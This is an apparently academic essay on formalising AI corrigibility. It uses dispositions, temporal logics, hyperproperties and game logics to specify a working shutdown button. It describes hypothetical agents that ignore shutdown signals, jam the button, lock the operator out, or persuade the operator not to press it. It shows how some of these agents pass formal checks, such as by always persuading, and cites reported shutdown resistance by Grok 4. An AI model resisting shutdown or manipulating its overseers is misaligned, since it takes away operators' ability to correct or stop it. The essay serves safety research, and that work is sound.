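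Mimics are also a problem for Lewis's analysis. The defier on a breaker has the intrinsic property of needing electricity to run. If the signal arrived, the signal and this property would together cause the machine to turn off. The breaker would also be a cause, but it lies outside the machine, and clause 4 concerns only the machine's own properties. So the analysis implies that the defier is disposed to turn off when the signal arrives.

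Lewis would reply that we have to specify the manifestation. Fragile things break by a direct and standard process, and having someone tear them apart isn't one. But some dispositions don't require such a process. HIV, for example, is lethal even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

So we have to decide whether obedience is more like fragility or more like lethality. If its manifestation is just "off", any route to shutdown counts, including the breaker. If its manifestation is "shuts down by its own response to the signal", an agent that defies the signal and is stopped by the breaker doesn't qualify. The stricter reading fits the idea of a cooperative agent, but the fact "off" can't express it, because "off" is true whatever stopped the machine.

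### In defence of the simple analysis

Choi and Lars Gundersen think that the simple analysis is right and that the alleged counterexamples misdescribe the objects' dispositions. On their view, a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing, and it would indeed break if struck without packing. Similarly, Choi holds that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck while the man who hates styrofoam is nearby. On this view, however we describe the trigger, an object has the disposition exactly when the corresponding conditional is true.

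This has the advantage of treating finks, masks and mimics alike, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each. It also fits what an operator wants to know. The defier on a breaker is disposed to switch off when a signal arrives in this building, but not in a building without a breaker. Someone about to press the button needs to know the first fact, and an engineer considering moving the agent to another site needs to know the second.

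The drawback is that a thing can gain or lose a disposition through a change in its surroundings alone. Two wires could be identical atom for atom, yet one would be live and the other dead because only one was attached to an electro-fink. Lewis finds this harder to accept than the failure of the simple analysis. His argument is weaker if some dispositions are extrinsic anyway.

### Is corrigibility intrinsic?

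McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic. Suppose a city relies on a foreign power's sensors and anti-aircraft weapons, which stand outside the city's borders. If the foreign power withdraws them, the city becomes vulnerable to attack, although nothing inside it has changed. McKitrick rejects the view that the city was vulnerable all along and the weapons only masked this, because we would not call a woman surrounded by bodyguards as vulnerable as her exact duplicate alone in Central Park at night.

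A disposition doesn't become extrinsic merely because we mention other things in describing it. Cyanide on a planet without people is still poisonous to humans. McKitrick borrows Sydney Shoemaker's example of the key to his front door. The key's disposition to open locks of a certain design is intrinsic, but its disposition to open *his front door* is extrinsic, because the key would lose it if someone changed the lock.

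A disposition to obey can be of either kind. "Shuts down when it receives a signal in this format" is like a key's disposition to open locks of a certain design, and the complier would keep it even in a sealed vault. "Shuts down when its operators ask" is like the key's disposition to open a particular door. If the operators installed a new button that sent signals in another format, the complier would stop responding to them even though nothing inside it had changed.

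Non-influence depends even more on the surroundings, because the operators' ability to correct the agent depends partly on the operators themselves. The persuader's speech might convince one operator never to touch the button and make another reach for it at once, so the same attempt to manipulate can have different effects on human control.

Carey and Everitt treat their shutdown property as a joint property of an agent and a human. Among other things, it requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever shutdown is needed. An exact copy of the agent could therefore lack the property if its overseer were less attentive. A label on the agent's program can't capture such a property, so a model of corrigibility has to include the operator and the shutdown button as well as the agent.

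### Naming the trigger and the circumstances

Thorstad states the shutdown problem relative to circumstances C. In C, an agent must shut down when someone requests it, whether by pressing a button or in some other way, and must not try to prevent such requests. For arguments about existential risk, Thorstad takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

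The choice of circumstances C can reverse the verdict on an agent. An agent might ignore shutdown requests during harmless tasks but obey them whenever a catastrophe threatens. It would meet the obedience condition for Thorstad's C but fail it if C covered all circumstances. An agent with the opposite habits would pass every harmless test but ignore shutdown requests when a catastrophe threatened. Whether either agent is "disposed to shut down when asked" has no definite answer unless we specify the circumstances.

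The trigger needs the same care. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, whether Grok 4 was disposed to shut down when asked depended heavily on what counted as asking. With a plain instruction to comply, it resisted most of the time. It still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that shutdown took precedence over its current task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction was to take priority over any other instruction.

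Percentages like these suggest that dispositions come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman propose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that x is disposed to M in C if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case is a fully specific scenario. This handles finks and masks well, because a fragile glass would break in most scenarios in which something strikes it, even if a sorcerer is protecting it now. But it is hard to say what a proportion of infinitely many scenarios is, and how much weight each should have.

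If the highest-stakes occasions are rare, an agent that resists only then could obey in nearly all cases and so count as corrigible. Raising the required proportion is a clumsy way to exclude such an agent. It would be better to treat those occasions as a separate C and require obedience there too.

Anyone who proposes a formal language for corrigibility should therefore name the trigger and the circumstances. They should also show whether the language can correctly express what would happen if the signal arrived, even when it never does, and whether its formulas can take account of the causal basis, so that they distinguish a complier from a defier on a breaker.

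## Requirements on all runs and comparisons between runs

The same-run argument is about formulas that describe one run, but engineers usually apply LTL to all of a system's runs. A *model checker* is a program that determines whether a formula is true of every run allowed by a model of the system and, if not, returns a run that violates the formula. If the model lets the operator press the button, some of its runs contain a press, even if nobody ever presses the real button.

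Applied in this way, G(p → X off) distinguishes the complier from the defier. The defier fails because its model includes a run with a press at step 2 and the agent still at work at step 3. The complier passes because on every run the agent is off one step after a press. The machine with a timer that switches it off at step 3 also fails, because its model includes a run with a press at step 1 and the machine is still on at step 2.

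For obedience, then, ordinary model checking works. What the agent *would* do after a press is simply what it *does* on the runs that contain one. (The defier on a breaker passes too if the model includes the breaker.)

Lamport thinks that when people ask for something to be possible, they also want a conditional requirement on all runs. For example, a bank customer should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. Requiring only that a withdrawal be possible is too weak, since a meteorite could hit the machine and release money to someone without an account. The real requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons receives the money. By the same reasoning, "the operator can shut the agent down" should become "if the operator presses the button, the agent shuts down".

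This reply works only if the model includes button presses. If the operator in the defier's model never presses the button, the model contains only the quiet run, and the defier passes. The model must therefore be *open to presses*, meaning that whenever the agent is running, from step 1 on, the operator presses the button at the next step in some continuation. An engineer can assume this for a keyboard but not for the button, because the agent may be able to prevent the press.

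### The four machines on all their runs

Here is how each machine fares when we check all its runs, first with the candidate formula and then with a variant in which the trigger is the operator's reach (r) instead of the signal (p):

| Machine | G(p → X off) | G(r → X off) |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Holds | Holds |
| Defier | Fails | Fails |
| Blocker | Holds vacuously | Fails |
| Persuader | Holds | Holds |

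The blocker satisfies the first formula vacuously because no signal ever reaches it. It fails the second because the operator can still try to use the jammed button, and the agent keeps working when that happens. The second formula is therefore the better requirement for an operator who wants a working button. But the masked complier also fails it, because a network outage disabled its button. The formula can detect a disabled button but can't determine whether the agent or something else disabled it.

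The persuader satisfies both formulas however we model its operator. If the model allows a persuaded operator to press the button, the persuader shuts down at the next step, as both formulas require. If the model rules out a press, r and p are never true, so both formulas hold vacuously.

### Why no other linear-time formula helps

Even a more ingenious formula could not exclude the persuader, as the definitions in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) show. A *trace property* is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs belong to the set. If we delete some of those runs, the rest still belong to the set, so the system still satisfies any requirement on all runs that it satisfied before.

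If we delete every run in which the operator reaches for the button from the complier's model, only the quiet run is left. If persuasion always works, this is also the persuader's only run. So the persuader satisfies every LTL formula about r, p and off that the complier satisfies. The same is true of an agent that locks the control room door to keep the operator away from the button.

Programmers usually welcome this feature of trace properties, because a finished program often allows fewer runs than its specification but keeps every trace property the specification had. For a shutdown button it is a weakness, because "the button keeps working" requires certain runs to *exist*, and no linear-time requirement can express that.

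Adding a basic fact for "the agent is manipulating the operator" would exclude the persuader, but someone would first have to decide when that fact is true, as with the fact c ("the agent is corrigible").

### A robot that parks in the way

Software can exploit this gap without any motive to keep running. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer supplies an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the system, and a tool builds a controller that satisfies "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". The controller can satisfy this by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes this loophole, and *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that existing tools regularly produce controllers that use it.

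In their example, two robots share a maze of six cells, whose upper and lower rows connect only in the middle. The tool controls one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The tool may assume that the other robot will keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners. The engineer expects the robots to take turns in the middle. Instead, the tool's robot waits until the other one has moved to the upper row, drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the tool's robot no longer has to visit its own two corners.

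Majumdar and colleagues fix this by also requiring that, after any finite stretch of play, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumption. Their algorithm then finds the solution in which the robots take turns. They show that the new requirement is not a trace property by taking a system in which a certain state is always reachable and deleting every run except one that never visits that state. The requirement holds before the deletion and fails after it. Expressing this requirement takes a logic that can describe what remains possible from each state, such as the branching-time logic of the next section.

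### Vacuity detection

Engineers have a partial remedy, vacuity detection, that requires only an ordinary model checker. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) says that a system satisfies a formula *vacuously* if the formula holds but some part of it doesn't affect whether it holds. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously in a system that never sends requests. The paper cites a verification group at IBM in Haifa that regarded vacuity as a serious problem and found that when a new hardware design passed a check vacuously, there was always a real fault in the design, its specification or its environment.

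To test whether a part makes a difference, one can replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and run the check again. In G(p → X off), replacing "X off" with "false" gives a formula equivalent to

G ¬p

which means that the signal never arrives. The blocker satisfies this formula too, so it passed the original check vacuously. The complier violates it, and the model checker returns a run with a press as proof. Replacing p with "true" instead gives G X off, which means that the agent is off from step 1 onwards. An agent that switched itself off at once, whether or not anyone asked, would satisfy this. It too would have passed the original check vacuously, since the signal made no difference.

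No LTL formula can require that some run contain a press, but this test can still detect such a run, because G ¬p fails only if some run contains a press.

The replacement trick works only if making the part true always shifts the formula's truth value in the same direction, which may not hold if the part occurs more than once. Armoni and colleagues therefore consider every pattern of truth values the part could have along a run, and count the pass as vacuous if the formula holds for all of them. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that this test is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL model checking, so the added assurance takes fairly little extra computation.

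But a single run with a press is enough to pass the test. Suppose an agent obeys every signal but locks the control room door at step 5. Some of its runs contain a press at step 2, so it satisfies both formulas in the table non-vacuously, yet nobody can shut it down after step 5. The requirement of Majumdar and colleagues suggests adding the condition that a press should *remain* possible throughout the run.

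The test's result is also ambiguous for the persuader. If the model lets a persuaded operator press anyway, the persuader passes non-vacuously. If the model rules this out, the test flags the pass as vacuous, but it would also flag a complier whose operator never had a reason to press. According to *Temporal antecedent failure*, engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, it may be fine for a rule about what to do in a fire to be vacuous in a model without fires.

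Vacuity checks are routine in hardware design but not in software that runs AI agents. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that they are now a standard last step in commercial model checkers, but that the hand-written tests an agent's work has to pass have no equivalent. An agent could pass such a test because the situation the test was written for never arose, and nobody would be alerted.

### Properties of a whole set of runs

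A requirement that some run exist, or that two runs agree in some respect, concerns the whole set of a system's runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets. In one of their examples, a service contract requires the mean response time over all runs to be below one second. A slow run need not violate the contract, because fast runs can lower the mean.

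If a system satisfies a hyperproperty, deleting some of its runs can make it violate that hyperproperty, which can't happen with a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. If we delete runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, the set of possible outputs does depend on the secret.

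The best-known hyperproperty, *noninterference*, also comes from work on secrecy. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. Finkbeiner states it as a counterfactual, requiring the low-clearance user's observations to be identical to those that would result without the high-clearance user's actions.

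Non-influence has the same structure. If the agent is the high-clearance user and the operator is the low-clearance user, noninterference requires that the agent's acts make no difference to whether the operator tries to press the button. This is much closer to what we want from a corrigible agent than any formula about one run.

### One formula read aloud

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for such requirements. HyperLTL adds two quantifiers to LTL, ∀π ("for every run π") and ∃π ("for some run π"), and attaches a run to each basic fact, so r_π means that the operator reaches for the button on run π.

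Let s be the fact that the agent has spoken to the operator, and suppose for simplicity that it can speak only in its opening move. *Generalized noninterference*, a version of noninterference for systems whose behaviour isn't fully determined by their inputs, then becomes

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G((s_π ↔ s_π″) ∧ (r_π′ ↔ r_π″))

In words, the formula requires that for any two runs, there is a third in which the agent speaks exactly as in the first and the operator presses the button exactly as in the second. So if the operator can press at step 2 when the agent is silent, the operator must also be able to press at step 2 when the agent speaks.

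Suppose an *occasional persuader* tosses a coin before its opening move. On heads, it talks the operator out of ever pressing the button, and on tails it says nothing. In one run it speaks, and in another it is silent and the operator reaches for the button at step 2. Given these two runs, the formula requires a third in which it speaks and the operator reaches for the button at step 2. The occasional persuader violates the formula because its persuasion always works, so no such run exists.

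An *occasional greeter*, which says "good morning" on heads, passes because a greeted operator may still reach for the button at any step.

*Noninference*, a simpler related property, requires only that every run have a counterpart in which the agent is silent and the operator reaches for the button at the same steps. The occasional persuader satisfies it because an operator who heard nothing might also have left the button alone, so each run with a speech has a silent counterpart. An agent can therefore satisfy noninference while taking options away from the operator.

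A program can check either formula on a finite model. Finkbeiner reports that each switch between ∀ and ∃ in a HyperLTL formula adds another exponential to the complexity of checking it, but these two formulas have only one switch each.

Like the predicate "ready", even the stronger formula only concerns what is possible, so an agent that made a press very unlikely, but not impossible, could pass it. Clarkson and Schneider also define *probabilistic noninterference*, which compares probabilities. Applied to shutdown, it would require each pattern of reaching to be equally likely whatever the agent said, so the agent above would fail.

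### Influence that we want to allow

A ban on all influence would be too strict. It would prohibit the honest reports of broken safety measures that corrigibility requires, since such a report may give the operator a reason to press the button.

Security engineers have the same difficulty with password checkers, which must reveal whether a password is correct. Clarkson and colleagues solve it with *declassification*, which permits one specified leak and no others. Their formula requires two runs to have the same public output if they begin with the same public input and the password is correct in both or wrong in both.

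A similar formula for shutdown could compare only runs in which the agent has made the same honest reports. The agent could then influence the operator only through those reports. It would be hard to specify which reports to allow, though, because an agent can manipulate people by telling them only carefully selected truths.

### An agent that always persuades

The original persuader makes its speech on every run, without tossing a coin. For any two of its runs, the second can therefore also serve as the third run that generalized noninterference requires, so the persuader passes. An agent that fails this test because it sometimes persuades its operator could pass by always persuading them.

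The table compares the two formulas. A *constant greeter* is an agent that says "good morning" on every run and leaves the operator free to press.

| Agent | Generalized noninterference | Noninference |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Holds | Holds |
| Occasional greeter | Holds | Holds |
| Occasional persuader | Fails | Holds |
| Constant greeter | Holds | Fails |
| Persuader | Holds | Fails |

Noninference excludes the persuader only because the persuader has no silent run, and it excludes the harmless constant greeter for the same reason. A formula requiring some run to contain a reach would separate these two agents, but it would also exclude a constant greeter whose operator was content to let it work.

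Suppose one operator intends to press the button at step 2, but the agent's speech changes the operator's mind. Another operator never intended to press it and hears the same speech from the same kind of agent. In both systems, the agent speaks on every run and the operator never reaches for the button. The two sets of runs are identical, so every hyperproperty gives the same result for both systems, even though the speech prevented a press only in the first. The same-run argument therefore extends to sets of runs, and a more expressive logic for comparing the same runs would not avoid it.

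We could change the labels again to record what each operator intended at the start. The two systems would then have different runs, but an abandoned intention doesn't prove that the agent interfered, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A label for "would have pressed if the agent had kept quiet" would be more accurate, but it would already contain the comparison that we wanted the formula to express.

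The problem doesn't arise in Goguen and Meseguer's original setting, because their users are outside the machine. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, the machine has a next state for every combination of state and command, even if no user ever gives that command. If we remove the high-clearance user's commands from a run, the machine can still process the remaining input. In our models the agent is part of the system, and its policy is fixed. If the policy is to speak, the model has no transition to silence, and HyperLTL's quantifiers range only over the system's own runs.

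The agent's policy never stays silent, but we can restore the comparison by adding runs in which the agent does. For the operator who intended to press the button, there is then a run in which the agent stays silent and the operator reaches for the button at step 2, but no run in which the agent speaks and the operator reaches at step 2. Generalized noninterference therefore fails, as it should. The operator who never intended to press the button leaves it alone whether or not the agent speaks, so the formula still holds.

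We can't add every act physically available to the agent, because the complier could also give the persuader's speech, and its model would then fail. Someone has to choose which untaken acts count as leaving the operator alone. Silence is a natural choice for an agent that gives a speech, but a poor one for an agent that has found a fault in itself, since its silence may stop the operator from pressing.

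HyperLTL can compare the added runs once they are in the model, but it doesn't determine what happens in them. To specify them, a modeller has to know how the operator would respond to something the agent never does. The remedy for persuasion that Carey and Everitt propose, which a later section examines, also depends on such responses, because it requires a vigilant operator, one who would respond correctly in these cases.

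## Branching-time logic: what could happen next

An operator wants it to remain possible to press the shutdown button for as long as the agent is running. No requirement on all runs can express this, because any such requirement would still hold if every run containing a press were removed. *Branching-time logic* can express it, because its formulas describe what could happen next from a given state.

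### Computation trees and path quantifiers

A transition system's *computation tree* has the initial state at its root. Each node has an arrow to a fresh copy of every state that may come next, and the tree continues this way forever. Each branch that starts at the root is a run. In the complier's tree, the trunk is the quiet run, and a side branch leaves it at every step from step 1 on. On each side branch, the operator presses the button, and the agent is off from the next step onwards.

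*Computation tree logic* (CTL) adds two path quantifiers to the temporal operators: A, "on every branch from here", and E, "on some branch from here". In CTL a path quantifier and a temporal operator always come as a pair:

- AX φ and EX φ: φ is true at every possible next state, or at some possible next state;
- AF φ and EF φ: φ is true now or later on every branch, or on some branch;
- AG φ and EG φ: φ is true now and forever on every branch, or on some branch.

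A CTL formula is true or false of a state, while an LTL formula is true or false of a run. To compare the two, we can read an LTL requirement φ as Aφ, with a single "on every branch" at the front, since a linear-time specification usually covers all possible futures, as Emerson and Lei note in *Modalities for Model Checking*. CTL can switch from "every" to "some" partway through a formula, as in

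AG EF off

From every state the system can reach, some branch leads to shutdown. The complier is never off on its quiet run, yet EF off is true at every state along that run, because each of those states has a branch to shutdown.

### Why AG EF off has no LTL equivalent

For example, a system might have two states, "running" and "stopped", with off true only in "stopped". The system can stay in "running" or move to "stopped", and once it stops it stays stopped. AG EF off is true of this system because it can move to "stopped" at any point while it is running.

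Deleting the step from "running" to "stopped" leaves a system with only one run, which stays in "running" forever, so AG EF off is false of that system.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF off. Suppose some formula φ were. The first system satisfies AG EF off, so φ would be true of all its runs, including the one that stays in "running" forever. That run is the only run of the smaller system, so the smaller system would also satisfy φ, even though AG EF off is false of it.

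This proof adapts Emerson and Halpern's proof for the simpler formula EF P in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986). In *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980), Lamport had already proved a similar result by deleting runs, but Emerson and Halpern objected that no real program would have the sets of runs he used. One of his sets contains a run that stays in a state q forever and a run that leaves q after one step, but no run that leaves q after two. This violates Lamport's own assumption that what a program can do next depends only on its current state. The two-state system avoids the problem because it has every run its arrows allow.

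CTL, in turn, cannot express some LTL properties, such as F G P, which requires that P eventually becomes true for good. The natural attempt, AF AG P, is too strong. A system might start in a state where P holds and either stay there forever or spend one step in a state where P is false, then settle permanently in another state where P holds. P eventually holds for good on every run, so F G P is true. But on the run that never leaves the first state, the system could still leave at any step, so P is never guaranteed from then on and AF AG P is false.

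### The dispute between linear and branching time

The two logics correspond to two ways of understanding "not always". In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport recalls that people kept getting confused at a seminar on temporal logic around 1978. "It doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops, which is the linear reading. But to most computer scientists, "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" means that it *might* produce a wrong one, which is the branching reading.

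Lamport argued that linear time is better for reasoning about concurrent programs because only one of the many possible orders of events actually occurs when such a program runs. He thought branching time was better suited to nondeterministic algorithms, which pursue all their options at once and succeed if any one of them does.

He also pointed out that his branching logic could not express fair scheduling, which proofs about concurrent programs often assume. An example is the assumption that a process which is ready to run again and again will eventually get a turn. He added that such proofs also rely on the principle that P either happens eventually or never happens. In his branching logic this principle becomes AF P ∨ AG ¬P, which is false if P happens on one branch but not on another.

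Emerson and Halpern replied that both arguments apply only to the branching logic Lamport had defined. They used a richer language, CTL*, in which A or E can stand in front of any LTL formula. CTL* can express the fairness assumption, and it correctly expresses the principle as A(F P ∨ G ¬P), which is true in every system. They also pointed out a defect in linear-time specifications. If a program violates one, some run violates it, but the claim that such a run exists is not a linear-time requirement.

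Emerson and Halpern thought linear time generally adequate for verifying existing programs, where engineers mostly want to know what holds on all runs, but they thought branching time necessary when a specification has to guarantee that alternative futures are possible. In their example, several processes each serve a keyboard. A process must be able to wait forever for a character that nobody types, and also to receive one and move on. The linear requirement "every process waits forever or eventually moves on" doesn't guarantee this, because it also holds in a degenerate program whose processes can never wait forever.

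Lamport later rejected possibility altogether as a correctness requirement. He argued that if we know only that a system *might* produce the right answer, we still don't know what it will do. We want to know that it will never produce a wrong answer and that it will eventually produce the right one.

This is a good argument about a system's own output, but a shutdown button exists to preserve someone else's choice. The operator wants both pressing the button and not pressing it to stay possible, as in the keyboard example, and no statement about what will happen can express that.

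Lamport's warning does count against using AG EF off alone. Suppose a defier ignores every signal, but its power supply could fail at any step. AG EF off is true of this machine, because some branch from every reachable state leads to shutdown. The formula doesn't mention the button, so it can't require the button to work.

### A better candidate

The following formula links the possibility of a press to what follows it:

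AG((¬off ∧ ¬p) → EX p) ∧ AG(p → AX off)

The first half requires that whenever the agent is running and no signal is arriving, a signal could arrive at the next step. This requirement is new, and no LTL formula can express it. The second half requires that whenever a signal does arrive, the agent is off at the next step on every branch, which is the earlier candidate G(p → X off) checked on all runs.

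| Machine | Can a signal always arrive next? | Is the agent off after every signal? | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | Yes | True |
| Defier | Yes | No | False |
| Blocker | No | Yes, vacuously | False |
| Persuader | Depends on the model | Yes | Depends on the model |

The blocker fails the formula at the first state, because it jams the button on its first move, so no next state contains a signal. The agent that locks the control room door at step 5 passed the vacuity test, but it also fails this formula, because the first half has to hold at every state, including those after the door is locked.

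The formula is a close relative of the predicate "ready". If we attach the signal to a step, as we did for "ready", then "ready" becomes

EX q ∧ AX(q → off)

where q again means that a signal arrived one step ago. In TLA we had to write each machine's next-state action N into the definition. A CTL formula doesn't mention N, because its truth at a state already depends on the arrows that leave that state. We can therefore apply one formula to all the machines.

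An agent that finishes its job and switches itself off at step 10, whatever the operator does, violates the first half at step 9, because its only next state is off. We can exempt such states by adding ¬AX off to the condition before the arrow.

The formula also allows an agent to force a press, like the agent in the work of Soares and colleagues that does harm in order to get itself shut down. Anyone who wants to ban this as well can add

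AG((¬off ∧ ¬p) → EX ¬p)

so that the operator can always leave the button alone too.

### What counts as a possible press

As with "ready", the persuader passes if the modeller counts a persuaded operator as still able to press the button, and fails otherwise.

If we leave the press out of the model, the persuader fails, but so does a complier whose operator is content and would never press the button, because its model has no press either. Both machines now have the same tree, a single branch on which r, p and off are never true, so no formula of CTL or CTL* about these facts can separate them.

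To get both results right, the modeller would have to include a press for the contented operator and omit it for the persuaded one. But that means deciding in advance that the speech took away an ability and contentment did not, which is what we wanted the formula to determine.

We also can't use CTL* to compare a branch on which the agent speaks with one on which it stays silent, as we could in HyperLTL. CTL* has path quantifiers, but Clarkson and colleagues explain that only one path is in scope at any point in a formula. They therefore also define HyperCTL*, which extends CTL* so that a formula can refer to several paths at once. If the agent always speaks, the modeller would still have to add the silent branches to the model.

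The tree contains a branch only if the model's transition relation, its set of arrows, includes every step along it. An engineer can justify the arrow from a signal to shutdown by reading the shutdown routine or testing a copy of the agent. The arrow from a speech to a button press is harder to justify because it depends on a theory of how people respond to persuasion.

### "Would" falls between "every" and "some"

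The second half of the formula requires shutdown on every branch after a signal, which is too strong if unrelated accidents are possible. Suppose that, very rarely, a stray particle corrupts the complier's memory just after a signal arrives, and the complier keeps running. The model now has an arrow from a state with a signal to a state where the complier is still on, so AX off is false in the first state and the complier fails to satisfy the formula. Most people would still say that the complier would shut down if the operator pressed the button, just as a match would light if struck even though a gust of wind might blow it out.

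Replacing AX off with EX off lets the complier pass, but it is too weak. The defier with an unreliable power supply also passes, because its power might fail just after a signal.

No other CTL formula about r, p and off solves the problem. Suppose both machines have power supplies that can fail at any step, and the complier still has its rare memory fault. After a signal, each machine may be off at the next step or carry on working. At other times, each may carry on or lose power. The two trees therefore have the same shape and labels, even though the complier normally shuts down after a signal and the defier does so only when its power fails. CTL cannot express this difference because it does not distinguish normal transitions from accidental ones.

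Adding probabilities to the arrows would distinguish these two machines, but someone would have to choose a threshold. Another approach, covered in a later section, is to consider only the branches most similar to what actually happens.

### Checking a formula in every environment

So far the operator's and the agent's choices have been in the same tree. *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) distinguishes a *closed system*, whose own state completely determines its behaviour, from an *open system*, which interacts with an environment. An agent with a shutdown button is open, since its behaviour depends partly on what the operator does. Ordinary model checking treats the agent and the operator as one closed system, whose tree includes every button press the model allows.

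*Module checking* instead asks whether a formula holds in every environment. As Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Module Checking Revisited*, each environment induces a different behaviour of the system. We can picture each environment as a way of pruning the full tree. Wherever the next step is up to the environment, it may remove some of the options but must leave at least one. The system passes if the formula is true of every tree that can result.

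Kupferman and colleagues show that module checking and model checking give the same results for linear-time requirements. The results are also the same for AG(p → AX off), because removing branches can't create a new violation.

But EF off can fail after pruning. Suppose the complier's environment is an operator who never presses the button. Pruning then leaves only the quiet run, on which the agent is never off, so EF off and EX p are both false. The complier therefore fails AG EF off and the first half of the better candidate, although it has done nothing to prevent a press. The operator could still press the working button, but the pruned tree no longer contains that option.

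If the operator is the environment, module checking is a reasonable test of whether the system obeys, but not of whether the operator remains free to press the button. It also takes more computation than model checking. Model checking a CTL formula takes linear time, while Kupferman and colleagues prove that module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially. Hörz (2008), in a handout titled *Module Checking*, mentions that the problem is easier for a commonly used fragment of CTL that includes "always possibly" properties such as AG EF off.

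The test is more useful with the roles swapped, so that the operator, the button and the wire are the system and the agent is the environment. The agent can then prune its own options, but all the operator's options stay in the tree, so AG EF off requires that shutdown remain possible whatever the agent does. This fits Godefroid's description of module checking in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* as a way to analyse a game between a system and its environment, such as a malicious agent's attempt to break into a secure system.

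If the button can be jammed, the check fails, because one possible environment is an agent that jams it at once. It fails even if the engineers plan to install an agent that complies, because the check tests the shutdown mechanism with every agent they might connect to it. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the operator can cause a shutdown. EF off is true if any branch leads to shutdown, even one that requires a power cut as well as a button press.

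## Alternating-time logic: what the operator can enforce

The operator wants to be able to bring about a shutdown, whatever the agent does. EF off is too weak to express this, since a possible power cut can make it true, and AF off is too strong, because it requires a shutdown even if the operator wants the agent to keep running.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) can express this because it keeps track of who makes each choice. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), illustrate it with a requirement from hardware verification, that nothing should permanently block a processor from a memory cell. Engineers had written this in CTL as

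AG(EF read ∧ EF write)

which is true even if the processor gets access only when all the others help. The ATL version, for a processor called a, is

AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write)

Alur and colleagues use "collaborative possibility" for the requirement that processor a can get access if the others cooperate, and "adversarial possibility" for the requirement that it can get access no matter what the others do. AG EF off expresses collaborative possibility.

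### The button as a game

An ATL formula is true or false at each state of a *concurrent game structure*, which is a transition system with players. In every state, each player has at least one move. All players choose their moves simultaneously, and their combined choices determine the next state. A *strategy* for a player is a rule that picks a move after every finite sequence of states. If some players follow strategies and the rest may make any available move, the runs that can occur are the *outcomes* of those strategies.

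For a set A of players, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true in a state if the players in A have strategies that ensure φ eventually becomes true on every outcome. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ work likewise for "next" and "always". The old path quantifiers are the extreme cases. If A contains all the players, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the quantifier E ("on some branch"), and if A is empty, it means the quantifier A ("on every branch").

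Here is the shutdown button as a game between the operator and the agent:

| State | True facts | Who chooses | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Agent | leave alone → Open; talk → Talked; jam → Jammed |
| Open | – | Operator | wait → Open; reach → Signal |
| Talked | – | Operator | wait → Talked; reach → Signal |
| Jammed | – | Operator | wait → Jammed; reach → Dead press |
| Dead press | r | Nobody | → Jammed |
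| Signal | r, p | Agent | obey → Off; ignore → Open |
| Off | off | Nobody | → Off |

The operator's first turn comes at step 1, so the operator can press no earlier than step 2, one step later than before. Otherwise the game allows everything that the four machines and their operators did in the earlier runs.

At Start, ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩F off is true because the two players can get to Off together if the agent leaves the button alone, the operator reaches for it, and the agent obeys. But ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false because, whatever the operator does, the agent can jam the button or ignore every signal from a working one.

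### Two games with the same runs

ATL can distinguish systems that branching-time logic cannot. Suppose the control room has two buttons, and whenever the operator presses one, the agent jams one. The signal arrives if they pick different buttons. If both choose at the same moment, neither can guarantee the result. But if the agent first sees which button the operator is reaching for, it can jam that button and block the signal every time.

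The two versions have the same states and arrows, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in both. But ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X ¬p, which means the agent can keep the signal from arriving, is true only in the second. Alur and colleagues describe a similar pair of games, in which one player sets a variable x and the other sets y. Both games have the same possible runs, but the second player can keep y equal to x only if it sees the new value of x before choosing.

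The version with simultaneous choices is a form of the game "matching pennies". *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) uses that game to prove that when one side cannot ensure an outcome, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. So it isn't enough for a safety engineer to show that an agent cannot guarantee its own survival, because the operator may be equally unable to guarantee a shutdown. Wang also warns that harm may still occur under some combination of moves even if the system cannot ensure it.

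ATL also has a strict definition of power. In the simultaneous version, an operator who picked a button at random would get a signal through within ten attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Under ATL this operator is still powerless, because for any fixed plan, some sequence of guesses by the agent defeats it.

### Power and disposition

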